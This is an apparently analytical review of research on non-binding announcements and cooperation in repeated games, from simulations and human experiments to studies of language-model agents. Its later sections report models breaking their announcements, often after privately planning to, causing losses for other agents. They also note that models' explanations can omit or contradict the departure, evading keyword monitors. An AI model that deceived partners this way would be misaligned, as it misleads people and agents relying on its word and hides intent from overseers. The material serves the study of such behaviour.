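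Alexander (2015), in *Cheap talk, reinforcement learning, and the emergence of cooperation*, studied agents on a network that learn only from their own payoffs. Each agent has an urn containing balls for cooperation and defection. It draws a ball, takes that action, puts the ball back and adds more of the same colour according to the payoff. Actions with higher payoffs therefore become more likely, even though the agent has no need for information about the rules of the game. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, these agents learned to defect on a ring, a wheel and a grid. These payoffs correspond to r = 1, a much stronger dilemma than any in which Song and colleagues found high cooperation.

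Alexander then let the agents send signals, which had no meaning fixed in advance, before acting. Each agent drew its signals from a second urn, which included a special ball that made it invent a new signal, and it kept a separate urn of actions for each signal it had received. The payoff added weight to both the signal it sent and its response to the other agent's signal. The agents still learned to defect. In 100 simulations of five agents on a ring, cooperation had dropped to about 5% after 10,000 rounds and was still falling. Sorting partners by signal gives an agent several action urns instead of one, but with each urn it learns that defection earns a higher payoff.

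Cooperation appeared once the agents also discounted the past. At the start of every round, Alexander multiplied the weights in the urns by 0.95 and removed any signal whose weight had fallen below 0.01. The agents first learned to defect, as before, and then gradually to cooperate. This happened at different speeds on a ring of six agents, a star of ten, a branching tree of 13 and a 4 × 4 grid, each simulated 1,000 times.

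The explanation has several parts:

- **Old habits can't become too strong.** If a signal earns 1 point every round and loses 5% of its weight every round, its weight can't exceed 20. The special ball never loses weight, so agents keep inventing signals. Without discounting, the weights of old signals grow without limit and inventions become very rare.
- **A new signal starts without a bad reputation.** An agent that has never seen a signal is equally likely to cooperate or defect in response.
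- **Mutual cooperation adds more weight than mutual defection.** If two agents happen to cooperate after a new signal, they become more likely to use it and to cooperate again, while their other signals fade. Three rounds of discounting remove about 14% of a signal's weight.

Alexander's explanation uses payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, but the captions for the earlier simulations give 3 and 2. With the captions' payoffs, the ceilings on the weights would be 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 20. Cooperation would have a smaller advantage, but the argument would still hold.

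Discounting alone was not enough, because agents that discounted the past but couldn't invent signals quickly learned to defect. So cheap talk does contribute to cooperation in this model, even with no reasoning cost and no copying between neighbours. It supplies new signals, as in the model of Abolhasani and colleagues. An agent limited to a single fixed announcement could not abandon it once defectors had made it worthless.

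Alexander's networks also had no more than 16 agents, each meeting the same neighbours every round. An agent on a ring has only two partners, so it learns about a signal mostly from what those two did after sending it. The results therefore can't show whether the agents need a network or only repeated meetings with the same few partners.

### When links can change

Every network discussed so far is fixed, and Song and colleagues leave changing networks to future work. The effect of changing links probably depends on whether the changes are random or chosen by the agents. Random changes separate linked cooperators. On the lattice, about one or two of the silent defectors around a new pair of CC agents would switch to CC in each step, so slow changes would leave time for a cluster to form. If links changed as fast as agents copied one another, the population would behave much more like a well-mixed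 one.

Agents that can choose their links can defend themselves against lying better than agents in the lattice model can. A conditional cooperator can't distinguish a false signaller from another conditional cooperator by its announcement, but it can after one encounter. If it then cuts the link, the false signaller loses a payoff of 1 + r − γ in every later round. An unconditional cooperator could also cut the link after one encounter, without reading any messages. Announcements would still help an agent avoid silent defectors when it looks for a new partner, but it could identify false signallers only by their past behaviour.

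## What announcements add when partners meet again

An agent that has caught a partner sending a false signal can also keep the link and stop cooperating. If two agents remember each other's actions and may meet again, the prospect of losing future cooperation can keep both cooperating without any messages.

### How likely another round must be

Suppose two agents play the donation game, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Both use a grim-trigger strategy, like the cooperators in Skyrms's repeated game. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects in every later round.

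Each earns b − c per round while both cooperate, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. An agent that defects at the start gets b once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good if

(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

The dilemma strength r determines c/b, which equals r/(1 + r), so at r = 0.2 the chance of another round must be at least 1/6. With b = 6 and c = 1, a defector saves 1 point now and forfeits 5 in every later round. Cooperation also requires that the agents not know which round is the last. If they knew, both would defect in that round whatever had happened before. They would then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first round.

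Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible, but two agents that always defect are still in equilibrium, because an agent that cooperates alone loses c and gets nothing back. Suppose an agent thinks its partner uses the grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. The agent then does better by starting with cooperation only if p is above r(1 − δ)/δ.

| Chance of another round | Confidence needed at r = 0.2 | Confidence needed at r = 1 |
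|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 100% | Cooperation never pays |
| 2/7 | 50% | Cooperation never pays |
| 1/2 | 20% | 100% |
| 4/5 | 5% | 25% |
| 7/8 | 3% | 14% |

Dal Bó and Fréchette developed this measure, and Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) report in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* that it better predicts how often people cooperate in the laboratory than the condition on δ alone does.

An announcement can give an agent the confidence it lacked that its partner will cooperate. When partners meet again, an agent that says it will cooperate and expects to be believed does best to keep its word, so the announcement is self-committing. It isn't self-signalling, because an agent that plans to defect still gains b in the first round if its partner believes it. Repetition therefore makes the donation game resemble Aumann's stag hunt, where even an agent that plans to defect has a reason to say it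 will cooperate.

### Excuses for accidental defections

Agents sometimes defect by accident. For example, one of the two agents that share a credit might overdraw it by repeating a request it wrongly thought had failed. Under a grim trigger, one such accident ends cooperation for good. A partner that knew the overdraft was an accident could keep cooperating. The agent can announce that it was an accident, but an agent that overdrew on purpose can make the same announcement.

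Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, tested messages about intended actions with 312 people in Nottingham. Pairs played a repeated donation game with a 7/8 chance of another round, then changed partners and started again. In every round, the computer reversed each player's chosen action with probability 1/8. Players saw their partner's final action, but not the one the partner had chosen. In half of the sessions, they had to send "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A meant cooperation. The partner saw this message only after both had acted, so it could explain a move but not announce it in advance.

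In *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2016, working paper), a player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner gained 3 points in the low-return version or 4 in the high-return version. With r = 2 and r = 1 respectively, these are much harder dilemmas than those on the lattice. The next table shows the chance of another round that a grim trigger needs in each version. The figures for hidden errors come from applying Dvorak and Fehrler's condition for noisy games.

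| Version | Needed if players can see intentions | Needed if errors are hidden | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low return | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.875 |
| High return | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.875 |

In the high-return version, cooperation can be in a player's interest even without messages. In the low-return version, it would be in a player's interest only if players could tell accidental defections from deliberate ones, which honest messages would let them do.

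| Result | Low return | High return |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to cooperate in the first round, without and with messages | 39%, 28% | 47%, 60% |
| Chose to cooperate over all rounds, without and with messages | 25%, 21% | 33%, 44% |
| Messages that were true | 68% | 78% |
| Claims of cooperation that were true | about 39% | about 67% |
| Defections with a claim of cooperation that really were accidents | 8% | 24% |

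Messages raised cooperation when the return was high. The evidence that they lowered it when the return was low is weaker, because the drop in the first round was only marginally significant and the drop over all rounds was not significant.

Most messages were honest, partly because many players admitted to defecting. The fourth row of the table, calculated from the published shares, shows how reliable claims of cooperation were. In the low-return version, they were false more often than true. About 60% of deliberate defections came with an honest message in both versions, so higher returns didn't make defectors more honest. The overall rate of honesty was higher in the high-return version only because more people cooperated and had no reason to lie.

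Players were more forgiving of a defection when the partner claimed to have cooperated, but much less so when this happened twice in a row. In the high-return version, if a partner defected while claiming to have cooperated, 52% of players still cooperated in the next round, provided that the partner had cooperated and said so the round before. When a previously cooperative partner admitted to defecting, 29% did. When the partner had defected while claiming to have cooperated two rounds in a row, only 16% did.

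Believing excuses could lower or raise a player's earnings. In the working paper, Arechar and colleagues looked at high-return games in which the partner defected on the first move but claimed to have cooperated. If the claim was a lie, players who always opened with honest cooperation earned 0.19 points a round, compared with 0.37 for players without a consistent opening. If the claim was true, the honest cooperators earned 1.28 and the others 0.98. These averages come from just 33 and 20 games.

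Arechar and colleagues' conclusion that honest cooperation earned the most when returns were high is only partly convincing. The few players who seemed to always defect and claim they would cooperate earned 0.99 points a round, more than the 0.84 and 0.94 earned by players using the two honest, conditionally cooperative strategies. In simulations, the honest strategies did slightly better than constant lying, earning 1.14 against 1.09. When returns were low, constant lying was clearly the most profitable strategy.

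An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers suggests that the messages had limited effect because they were unreliable. When the experimenters revealed each player's intended action, most people responded to the intention and ignored accidental departures from it, and cooperation rose even when the returns to cooperation were low. Messages that players could falsify did not have this effect.

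### One conversation or many

People can say much more in a conversation than by choosing between two fixed messages. In the published version of their study, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) found that a chat before the first round is enough for high and stable cooperation if players can see each other's actions, but that players need to keep communicating during the game if they see only unreliable signals of those actions.

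The details that follow are from the 2018 working paper. Dvorak and Fehrler had 458 people in Konstanz play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 4/5 chance of another round after each one. Some pairs couldn't communicate, others could chat for two minutes before the first round, and others could also chat for 40 seconds before each later round. In some groups, players saw what their partner had chosen. In others, they saw only a signal of that choice, which was wrong 10% of the time. The signal was either public (seen by both players) or private (seen only by the player who received it).

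The table shows how often people cooperated in the last three of their seven games.

| What players saw | Chat | In the first round | After cooperating with a partner who seemed to defect | After both seemed to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choices | None | 38% | 26% | 5% |
| Actual choices | Before the game | 98% | 56% | 0% |
| Actual choices | Every round | 100% | 57% | 75% |
| Public signals | None | 28% | 43% | 8% |
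| Public signals | Before the game | 92% | 68% | 14% |
| Public signals | Every round | 97% | 79% | 34% |
| Private signals | None | 43% | 43% | 4% |
| Private signals | Before the game | 96% | 59% | 7% |
| Private signals | Every round | 98% | 73% | 37% |

One chat was enough to get nearly everyone to start by cooperating, but under noise this didn't last. Across all seven games, cooperation fell by 31 to 35 percentage points over 11 rounds when people could chat only beforehand, and by 8 points or less when they could chat every round. The statistical evidence for this difference was weaker in the last three games alone.

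The transcripts suggest why. In almost every pair, someone proposed that both cooperate, but few people discussed what to do after a bad signal. Pairs that could talk again dealt with bad signals as they came, mostly by exchanging information and expressing disappointment. Talking again also helped people start cooperating again after both had seemed to defect (last column). The 75% is a very rough estimate, because people who could see each other's choices and talk every round rarely reached that point.

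Excuses were far more reliable here than in Nottingham. When people whose partner had received a bad signal claimed to have cooperated, the claim was true 75% of the time with private signals and 84% with public ones. The difference probably has less to do with the medium than with how many people were cooperating, since an excuse is more believable where cooperation is common. If 95% of people cooperate and one signal in ten is wrong, about two thirds of bad signals are errors. In the high-return game of Arechar and colleagues, where players chose cooperation 44% of the time, only about one observed defection in ten was an accident.

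It's unclear how much of this would carry over to an announcement of intent alone. People who chatted about their relationship, or about nothing in particular, also tended to cooperate more, though this is only a correlation. Arechar and colleagues describe an experiment by Bochet and colleagues (2006) in which groups contributed to a shared pot over ten rounds. Chat rooms raised contributions almost as much as meeting face to face, while exchanging numbers through a computer had no effect.

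### Whether talk makes partners too forgiving

The ability to restart cooperation could also undermine it. A grim trigger deters defection because both agents would defect forever after a defection, which is bad for both. If they can talk, a defector can point this out and propose cooperating again, and its partner gains by accepting. An agent that expects to be forgiven has no reason to cooperate. Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation.

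Cooper and Kühn (2014), in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, built a game in which this argument should be decisive. Two players act as firms that set a low, medium or high price in each of two periods. If both set high prices throughout, each earns 60 and then 120, a total of 180. A player who undercuts the other with a medium price in the first period earns 114 at once. What follows depends on the response:

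- If both then set low prices, the cheat gets 30, for a total of 144.
- If both set medium prices, the cheat gets 90, for a total of 204.
- If the other player forgives and both set high prices, the cheat gets 120, for a total of 234.

Only the harshest response in the second period deters cheating in the first, but once the second period arrives, both players would rather skip that response. Talking between the periods should therefore let them agree to skip it, which would destroy cooperation in the first period.

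Cooperation was highest when players could chat between periods, and it never declined. Players forgave cheats, who lost less money than under any other form of communication. But the people they had cheated reproached them often and enthusiastically, and Cooper and Kühn think this replaced the financial punishment. An agent unaffected by reproach would be forgiven without being punished, so this result gives little reason to expect the same cooperation from AI agents.

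The same experiment suggests that stating intent alone may achieve little. When players could only announce the price they meant to set, cooperation rose at first and then collapsed. It also collapsed when they could choose a punishment from a fixed menu, because the punishments they chose were too mild. With free chat before the game, cooperation eventually recovered. Players who had threatened a sufficiently harsh punishment were an estimated 40% less likely to cheat, and those who had received such a threat were 26% less likely. Making a promise reduced a player's own cheating by 19%, but receiving one had no effect.

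Agents can also agree on a punishment that nobody wants to cancel. Dvorak and Fehrler describe one in their online appendix, in which the offender cooperates for one round after a defection while its partner defects, and then both cooperate again. In the donation game with b = 6 and c = 1, the partner earns 6 in the punishment round instead of 5, so it has no wish to skip it. The offender gained 1 by defecting but now gets −1 instead of 5, a loss of 6. The loss outweighs the gain if the chance of another round is above 1/6, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. Above that threshold, the offender also does better to accept the punishment, because refusing saves 1 now and only postpones the loss of 6.

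This makes announcements useful. "I will cooperate next round even if you don't" is still cheap talk, but the partner can check it after one round and risks nothing by waiting. Noise complicates this, because an offender may defect again and hope that an error hides it. With the payoffs and error rate in their experiment, Dvorak and Fehrler had to add a round of mutual defection to make the punishment work under public signals.

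### Returning partners, records and strangers

All these results are for partners who keep meeting. If an agent deals with someone new each time, what matters is whether the new partner can find out what the agent did before.

Suppose each later partner sees an agent's record with probability q and refuses to cooperate if the agent has cheated. A cheat still gets b from partners that don't see the record, so the condition for cooperation becomes δq ≥ c/b, where δ is the chance of another encounter with anyone. At r = 0.2, δ must be at least 1/3 if half of all partners see the record, compared with 1/6 if all of them do.

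| Who the next partner is | What happens to an agent that breaks its word | What an announcement can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | The victim withholds cooperation | Start cooperation, explain accidents and arrange repairs |
| A new agent that can see the record | Partners that check withhold cooperation | The same, and give later partners a promise to compare with the action |
| A new agent with no record to see | Usually nothing | Little, unless agents mind lying or the partner only needs reassurance |

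An agent's record has to show what it did as well as whether it kept its word. An agent that always announces defection and then defects is perfectly honest, but nobody should cooperate with it. A record of actions alone is also misleading, because an agent that refuses to help a known cheat looks like a defector. If it announces the refusal and the reason beforehand, later partners can check the reason against the cheat's own record. These points are deduced from the payoffs, and whether reputation works among language-model agents is an empirical question.

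Repeated play with strangers usually gives an agent no reason to keep its word, and most senders in Charness's prisoner's dilemma broke theirs. Small closed groups can be an exception, because a victim who starts defecting against others may set off a chain of defections that eventually reaches the original cheat. Dvorak and Fehrler report that Camera and colleagues (2013) found that repeated communication had a positive effect when people changed partners at random within a group after every round.

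Repetition is not sufficient for cooperation. When Dvorak and Fehrler's participants could see each other's choices but not talk, only 38% cooperated in the first round, even though the chance of another round was well above the 1/2 needed for a grim trigger to sustain cooperation. Repetition is not always necessary either, since some people keep promises to strangers and the lattice models sustain cooperation among agents with no memory. But in a donation game, self-interested agents that choose their own best action will cooperate only if defecting has some future consequence, and an announcement can't create one.

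If agents have fixed neighbours and remember what each one did, a one-in-six chance of meeting again can sustain cooperation between each pair at r = 0.2. This does not require clusters, copying or a reasoning cost.

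## Whether language-model agents do what they announce

Some people keep non-binding promises even to strangers, because breaking their word bothers them. A language model might behave similarly, since it learns from human writing and its developers train it further to behave well. Experiments show that models often depart from their announcements, and that how often they do so is a poor guide to how much they cooperate.

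### Announcements that the models did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models from six developers in six games, each played once. Every prompt contained the rules, an instruction to maximise the model's own payout, the model's announcement and those of the other players, and a request for the model's actual choice. The games had three to five players, but the other players existed only as announcements in the prompt. The researchers ran each prompt five times and used the most common answer.

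On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash and hardly changed with the number of players.

The main limitation is that the models did not make these announcements themselves. The researchers wrote each "promise" into the prompt so that every model would face the same scenarios. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six, and the scenarios cover every possible announcement. A model that ignored its announcement would therefore depart from it by chance half the time in the two-action games and five sixths of the time in the six-action games, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini departed from its announcements at a rate of 66.7% at every group size.

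The 56.6% average is therefore better evidence that assigned announcements had little influence on most models than that the models lie more than half the time. Qwen3-30B was the clearest exception. In a game where players pay into a shared pot, it always contributed exactly what the prompt said it had announced.

Shi and colleagues argue that models that break commitments assigned to them would probably also break their own. That is plausible, but a model might treat its own words differently from words someone else attributed to it.

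### Who gains from a departure

Shi and colleagues sort departures into four classes by how they affect the model and the group, assuming that the other players do what they announced. The last column of the table shows how often the models made each kind of departure when the scenario allowed it.

| Class | Model's own payoff | Outcome for the group | Rate when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Higher | The same or better | 72.9% |
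| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | The same or lower | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | The same or lower | The same or worse | 19.3% |

Breaking an announcement can be the right thing to do. In the fishing game with three players, the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds 9. Suppose the model has announced a catch of 2 and the others have announced 4 each. If everyone does as announced, the total is 10 and nobody gets anything. If the model takes 1 fish instead, the total is 9, so the lake survives and the model earns 1 instead of 0.

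Selfish departures matter most for social dilemmas such as the Diner's Dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive dish gives 10 and costs 8. With five diners, switching to the expensive dish adds 5 to a diner's enjoyment and 1.2 to its share of the bill, so the diner gains 3.8 whatever the others order. But each diner gets 3 if all order cheap dishes and 2 if all order expensive ones. The gain from defecting is therefore 3.8 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection, which makes this a far harder dilemma than the lattice models with r = 0.2.

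In the ten scenarios with five diners, GPT-5 always ordered the expensive dish, so it broke its announcement in the five scenarios (50%) where it had supposedly announced the cheap one. Llama-3.3-70B broke its announcement more often (60%) but cooperated far more, ordering the cheap dish in nine of the ten scenarios. Most of the announcements it broke were to order the expensive dish.

### What the explanations mention

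Shi and colleagues also used another model, GPT-5.1, to grade the explanations for 20,428 departures. The percentages in the next table come from adding up their counts for all nine models.

| What the explanation contains | Share of departures |
|---|---|
| No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| The announcement, but not the departure from it | 4.3% |
| The departure, in neutral words such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
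| Words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| Strategic reasoning, for example that the action is private | 11.5% |

The models differed widely. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its departures and Qwen3-235B in only 19%.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the typical departure from an announcement looks more like unreflective payoff maximisation than deliberate deception. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, some developers filter the reasoning that users see, and a model has little reason to discuss a promise it never made. The models' explanations also don't always match their actions. In one published example, the model reasons that it should keep its announcement and catch no fish, but its recorded catch is 5.

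A monitor that searched agents' reasoning for words such as "lie" or "betray" would miss most broken announcements.

### Announcements that agents made themselves

In *When Agents Lie*, published in July 2026, Shi and colleagues let agents write their own announcements. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent went through four steps:

1. It wrote a private plan, covering both what it would do and what it would announce.
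2. It made its announcement, after seeing those of the agents before it.
3. It read all the announcements and privately chose an action.
4. It saw what everyone had done and rated how far it trusted each of the others, from 1 to 5. The prompt for its next plan included these ratings.

Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in 126 conditions, each with 20 groups of five agents. All agents in a group used the same model in 18 conditions, and groups mixed models in the other 108. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in the single-model groups.

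| Game | What is at stake | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |
| Public Goods | Contributions grow by half, then all share them equally | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses 5 unless somebody volunteers | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out is enjoyable only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
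| Fishing | The lake collapses if the total catch is too high | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Diner's Dilemma | Diners share the cost of expensive dishes | 97% | 27% | 98% |

The rates of broken announcements range from 0% for Claude in the Weakest Link to 98.6% for Llama in the El Farol Bar. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Llama broke its announcements least often in the fishing game, where GPT-5.2 and Claude broke theirs more than half the time.

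Incentives explain part of this pattern. The Weakest Link resembles a stag hunt with several levels of effort, and an agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to work hard. GPT-5.2 and Claude were most honest in this game, and Claude's agents all announced and made the maximum effort in every round. But GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its announcements in the first round, although it had no obvious reason to mislead anyone.

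### Plans to depart from the announcement

When agents broke an announcement, they had often privately planned to do so. In the Diner's Dilemma, this was true of nearly all the announcements that GPT-5.2 and Llama broke. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, it was true of only 4.5% of those that GPT-5.2 broke.

The difference is consistent with the incentives in the two games. Ordering the expensive dish is best for a diner whatever the others do, so an agent can settle on it before hearing from them. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, an agent does best to volunteer only if nobody else will. It might honestly announce that it will volunteer, then decide against it when others offer.

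The experiment may have encouraged agents to plan actions that differed from their announcements. The planning prompt asked separately what the agent would do and what it would announce, which suggests that the two could differ, and later prompts repeated the plan. All the prompts told agents to maximise their own outcome. An owner who asked an agent to be honest or to protect a business relationship might see different behaviour. Shi and colleagues add that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the action.

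### Becoming honest without becoming cooperative

The averages don't show the large changes over the ten rounds. The next table shows them for two games in which agents have an incentive to defect. In the Diner's Dilemma, payoffs are 2 if everyone defects and 3 if everyone cooperates. In Public Goods, the corresponding payoffs are 5 and 7.5.

| Game | Model | Broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Average payoff, round 1 to round 10 |
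|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% | 2.00 to 2.00 |
| Diner's Dilemma | Llama 4 Maverick | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 2.96 to 3.00 |
| Public Goods | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% | 5.12 to 5.03 |
| Public Goods | Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% | 5.00 to 6.07 |
| Public Goods | Llama 4 Maverick | 89% | 87% | 87% | 90% | 5.99 to 5.21 |

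In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6% in the second. The rate fell because the agents, which had announced cheap dishes at first, then mostly announced the expensive ones they kept ordering. Their payoff therefore stayed at 2.00, even as their trust in each other rose from 1.00 to 2.92 over the ten rounds.

In Public Goods, Claude's agents became more honest and more cooperative. Their payoffs imply that their average contribution rose from nothing to about 2.1 of the 5 tokens available, since an agent's average payoff in this game is 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2's agents became just as honest, but by the last round they were announcing that they would contribute almost nothing and then doing so.

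Either the announcements or repeated play with the same partners could explain why Claude's contributions rose. Shi and colleagues did not run the games without announcements, so their results can't separate the two effects.

### When broken announcements do harm

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98% of their announcements by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 on average, almost the full reward for mutual cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.00.

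Llama's agents nevertheless gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5. A reputation system that recorded only whether agents kept their word would rate Llama's agents as badly as GPT-5.2's, and worse than Claude's, which mostly defected as they had announced.

Other broken announcements were harmful. In the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma, 98% of Llama's agents announced that they would volunteer and none did, so every agent lost 5. About 60% of Claude's agents also announced that they would volunteer and then didn't, and again every agent lost 5. In this game, a false announcement may convince the others that they don't need to volunteer.

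### Groups with models from different companies

Mixing models produced large and lasting differences in payoffs in the Diner's Dilemma. The table shows results for groups in which one agent used a different model from the other four and made its announcement first.

| Single agent | Other four agents | Single agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
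| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Llama's disadvantage appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Letting the single Llama agent announce last, after hearing everyone else, lowered its payoff slightly among Claude agents and substantially among GPT-5.2 agents.

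Shi and colleagues attribute the gaps to Llama treating announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. On this account, Llama orders the cheap dish when the others announce that they will, and the others take advantage of it.

The detailed results don't fit this explanation well. If the other four agents order expensive dishes, an agent gets 2 by doing the same and −1.8 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's payoffs therefore imply that it ordered the cheap dish about 52% of the time among Claude agents and 31% among GPT-5.2 agents. The Claude agents in these groups broke only 14% of their announcements, so they mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered it. The GPT-5.2 agents broke 79% of theirs. So Llama cooperated more with agents that announced defection than with agents that falsely promised to cooperate.

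A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to cooperate in this game whatever the others announce, and cooperates less when they defect. This would also explain why its agents cooperate with each other after announcing the opposite. The risk for someone deploying the agents is similar either way, because an agent that does well among copies of itself may do badly among other companies' agents. But if Llama isn't misunderstanding the announcements, agreeing on what they mean won't solve the problem.

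The gaps were much smaller in Public Goods, at most 0.45 points. A large gap doesn't always mean exploitation. In the El Farol Bar game, a single Claude agent earned 7 to 9 points more than the four Llama agents around it, but only because they stayed home while it went to the bar.

### The same games with and without messages

Measuring what messages add requires comparing the same game with and without them. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) made this comparison in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, using four small models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents for ten rounds each, without telling the agents when the game would end. In half of the pairs, both agents sent a one-sentence, non-binding message before each choice.

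The pairs played one of four games, all with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 in different arrangements. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. The experiment presented each game in six ways, for example as a business decision or a matter of international relations.

| Game | An agent's best choice | Both cooperate, without messages | Both cooperate, with messages |
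|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Always defect | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Snowdrift | The opposite of its partner's choice | 48.3% | 75.3% |
| Stag hunt | The same as its partner's choice | 55.9% | 82.5% |
| Harmony | Always cooperate | 57.5% | 83.4% |

The best choices in the table apply to a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised mutual cooperation by 30 percentage points. Individual cooperation rose from 58.6% to 82.1%, and the average payoff per round rose from 2.34 to 2.74.

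With messages, mutual cooperation rose by 26 to 30 points in all four games, including Harmony. In Harmony, cooperating is best whatever the partner does, so agents have no temptation to defect and no need to trust their partners. If messages worked mainly by reassuring partners, they should have had a large effect in the stag hunt and a very small one in Harmony. The similar increases suggest that messages mostly fixed a problem other than distrust.

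### Agents that alternated between actions

The problem was that agents without messages often alternated between actions. They changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, compared with 18.9% for agents with messages. An agent that picked each action independently at random would switch at most half the time on average, so many of the agents without messages were following a pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma without messages, 80% of Qwen agents and 86% of Granite agents switched in every round.

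An agent that switches between cooperating and defecting every round cooperates in five rounds out of ten. If it then settles on cooperation, its cooperation rate doubles, even if it never weighed the temptation to defect against trust. The gains in the prisoner's dilemma were largest in the two models that alternated most.

| Model | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages | Increase in percentage points |
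|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.7% | 90.5% | 47 |
| Granite 3.3 | 48.3% | 75.6% | 27 |
| Gemma 2 | 71.8% | 82.3% | 11 |
| Falcon 3 | 70.5% | 79.8% | 9 |

The increases of about 10 points for Gemma and Falcon are probably a better guide to what messages add when agents don't alternate so regularly. They occurred even though the game gives agents an incentive to defect, but the partners met repeatedly, so the result may not apply to strangers who meet once.

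*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the same four models, supports this reading. It used only the prisoner's dilemma and measured how smoothly the average cooperation rate changed from round to round. Messages made these changes significantly smoother in 17 of 24 combinations of model and framing, although the prompts told agents that messages were non-binding and that they should interpret them cautiously.

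Lorè and Heydari also repeated the experiment with random sampling turned off. Without messages, cooperation still swung sharply between rounds in all six framings among Granite agents and in five among Qwen agents. Random sampling therefore doesn't explain the instability. Messages removed most or all of it, but in networks of 50 agents, full-sentence messages had only small effects.

Lorè and colleagues found that messages made choices significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, but less steady in five. All five involved Falcon or Gemma in games presented as social or team interactions.

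### Belief in the message or a steadying effect of text

Messages might make agents' behaviour steadier because agents believe what their partners say, or because any text before a choice has that effect. To separate these explanations, Lorè and colleagues took games that agents had already played with messages and replayed each decision, replacing the latest message with different text and keeping the earlier history the same.

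Expected switching is the probability that two consecutive choices would differ, given the model's probability of cooperating in each round. If the probability of cooperating is 90% in both rounds, expected switching is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. The table shows by how many percentage points each text reduced expected switching compared with no text. Negative numbers mean that the text made choices less steady.

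| Text before the choice | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The agent's own message, labelled as the partner's | 13.1 | 5.4 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Unrelated text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

In Falcon, the unrelated text (statements such as "The sky is blue") steadied choices about as much as a real message did. In Qwen, it had more than half the effect. The content of messages therefore seems to matter in Qwen, but much of the effect doesn't depend on it.

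Lorè and colleagues emphasise a larger difference for Qwen, of 21 points, between a real message and unrelated text labelled as the partner's message. The label is the same in both cases, but the comparison probably overstates the value of a real message. Remarks about the sky may be a confusing reply to a strategic question, and they made choices less steady in all four models.

Qwen also responded just as strongly to its own message when the prompt presented it as the partner's. It responded much less, by 4.4 points, when the prompt presented the partner's message as its own. Qwen therefore seems to respond more strongly to statements that appear to come from a partner, which is some evidence of belief. But the effect doesn't require information about what this partner intends, perhaps because both agents usually send similar messages.

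The latest message had almost no immediate effect on Gemma and Granite agents. Yet across all games, messages reduced actual switching among Granite agents by 73.5 points. Most of this reduction must come from something the replays held constant, such as earlier messages or a history of steady play that messages had helped create.

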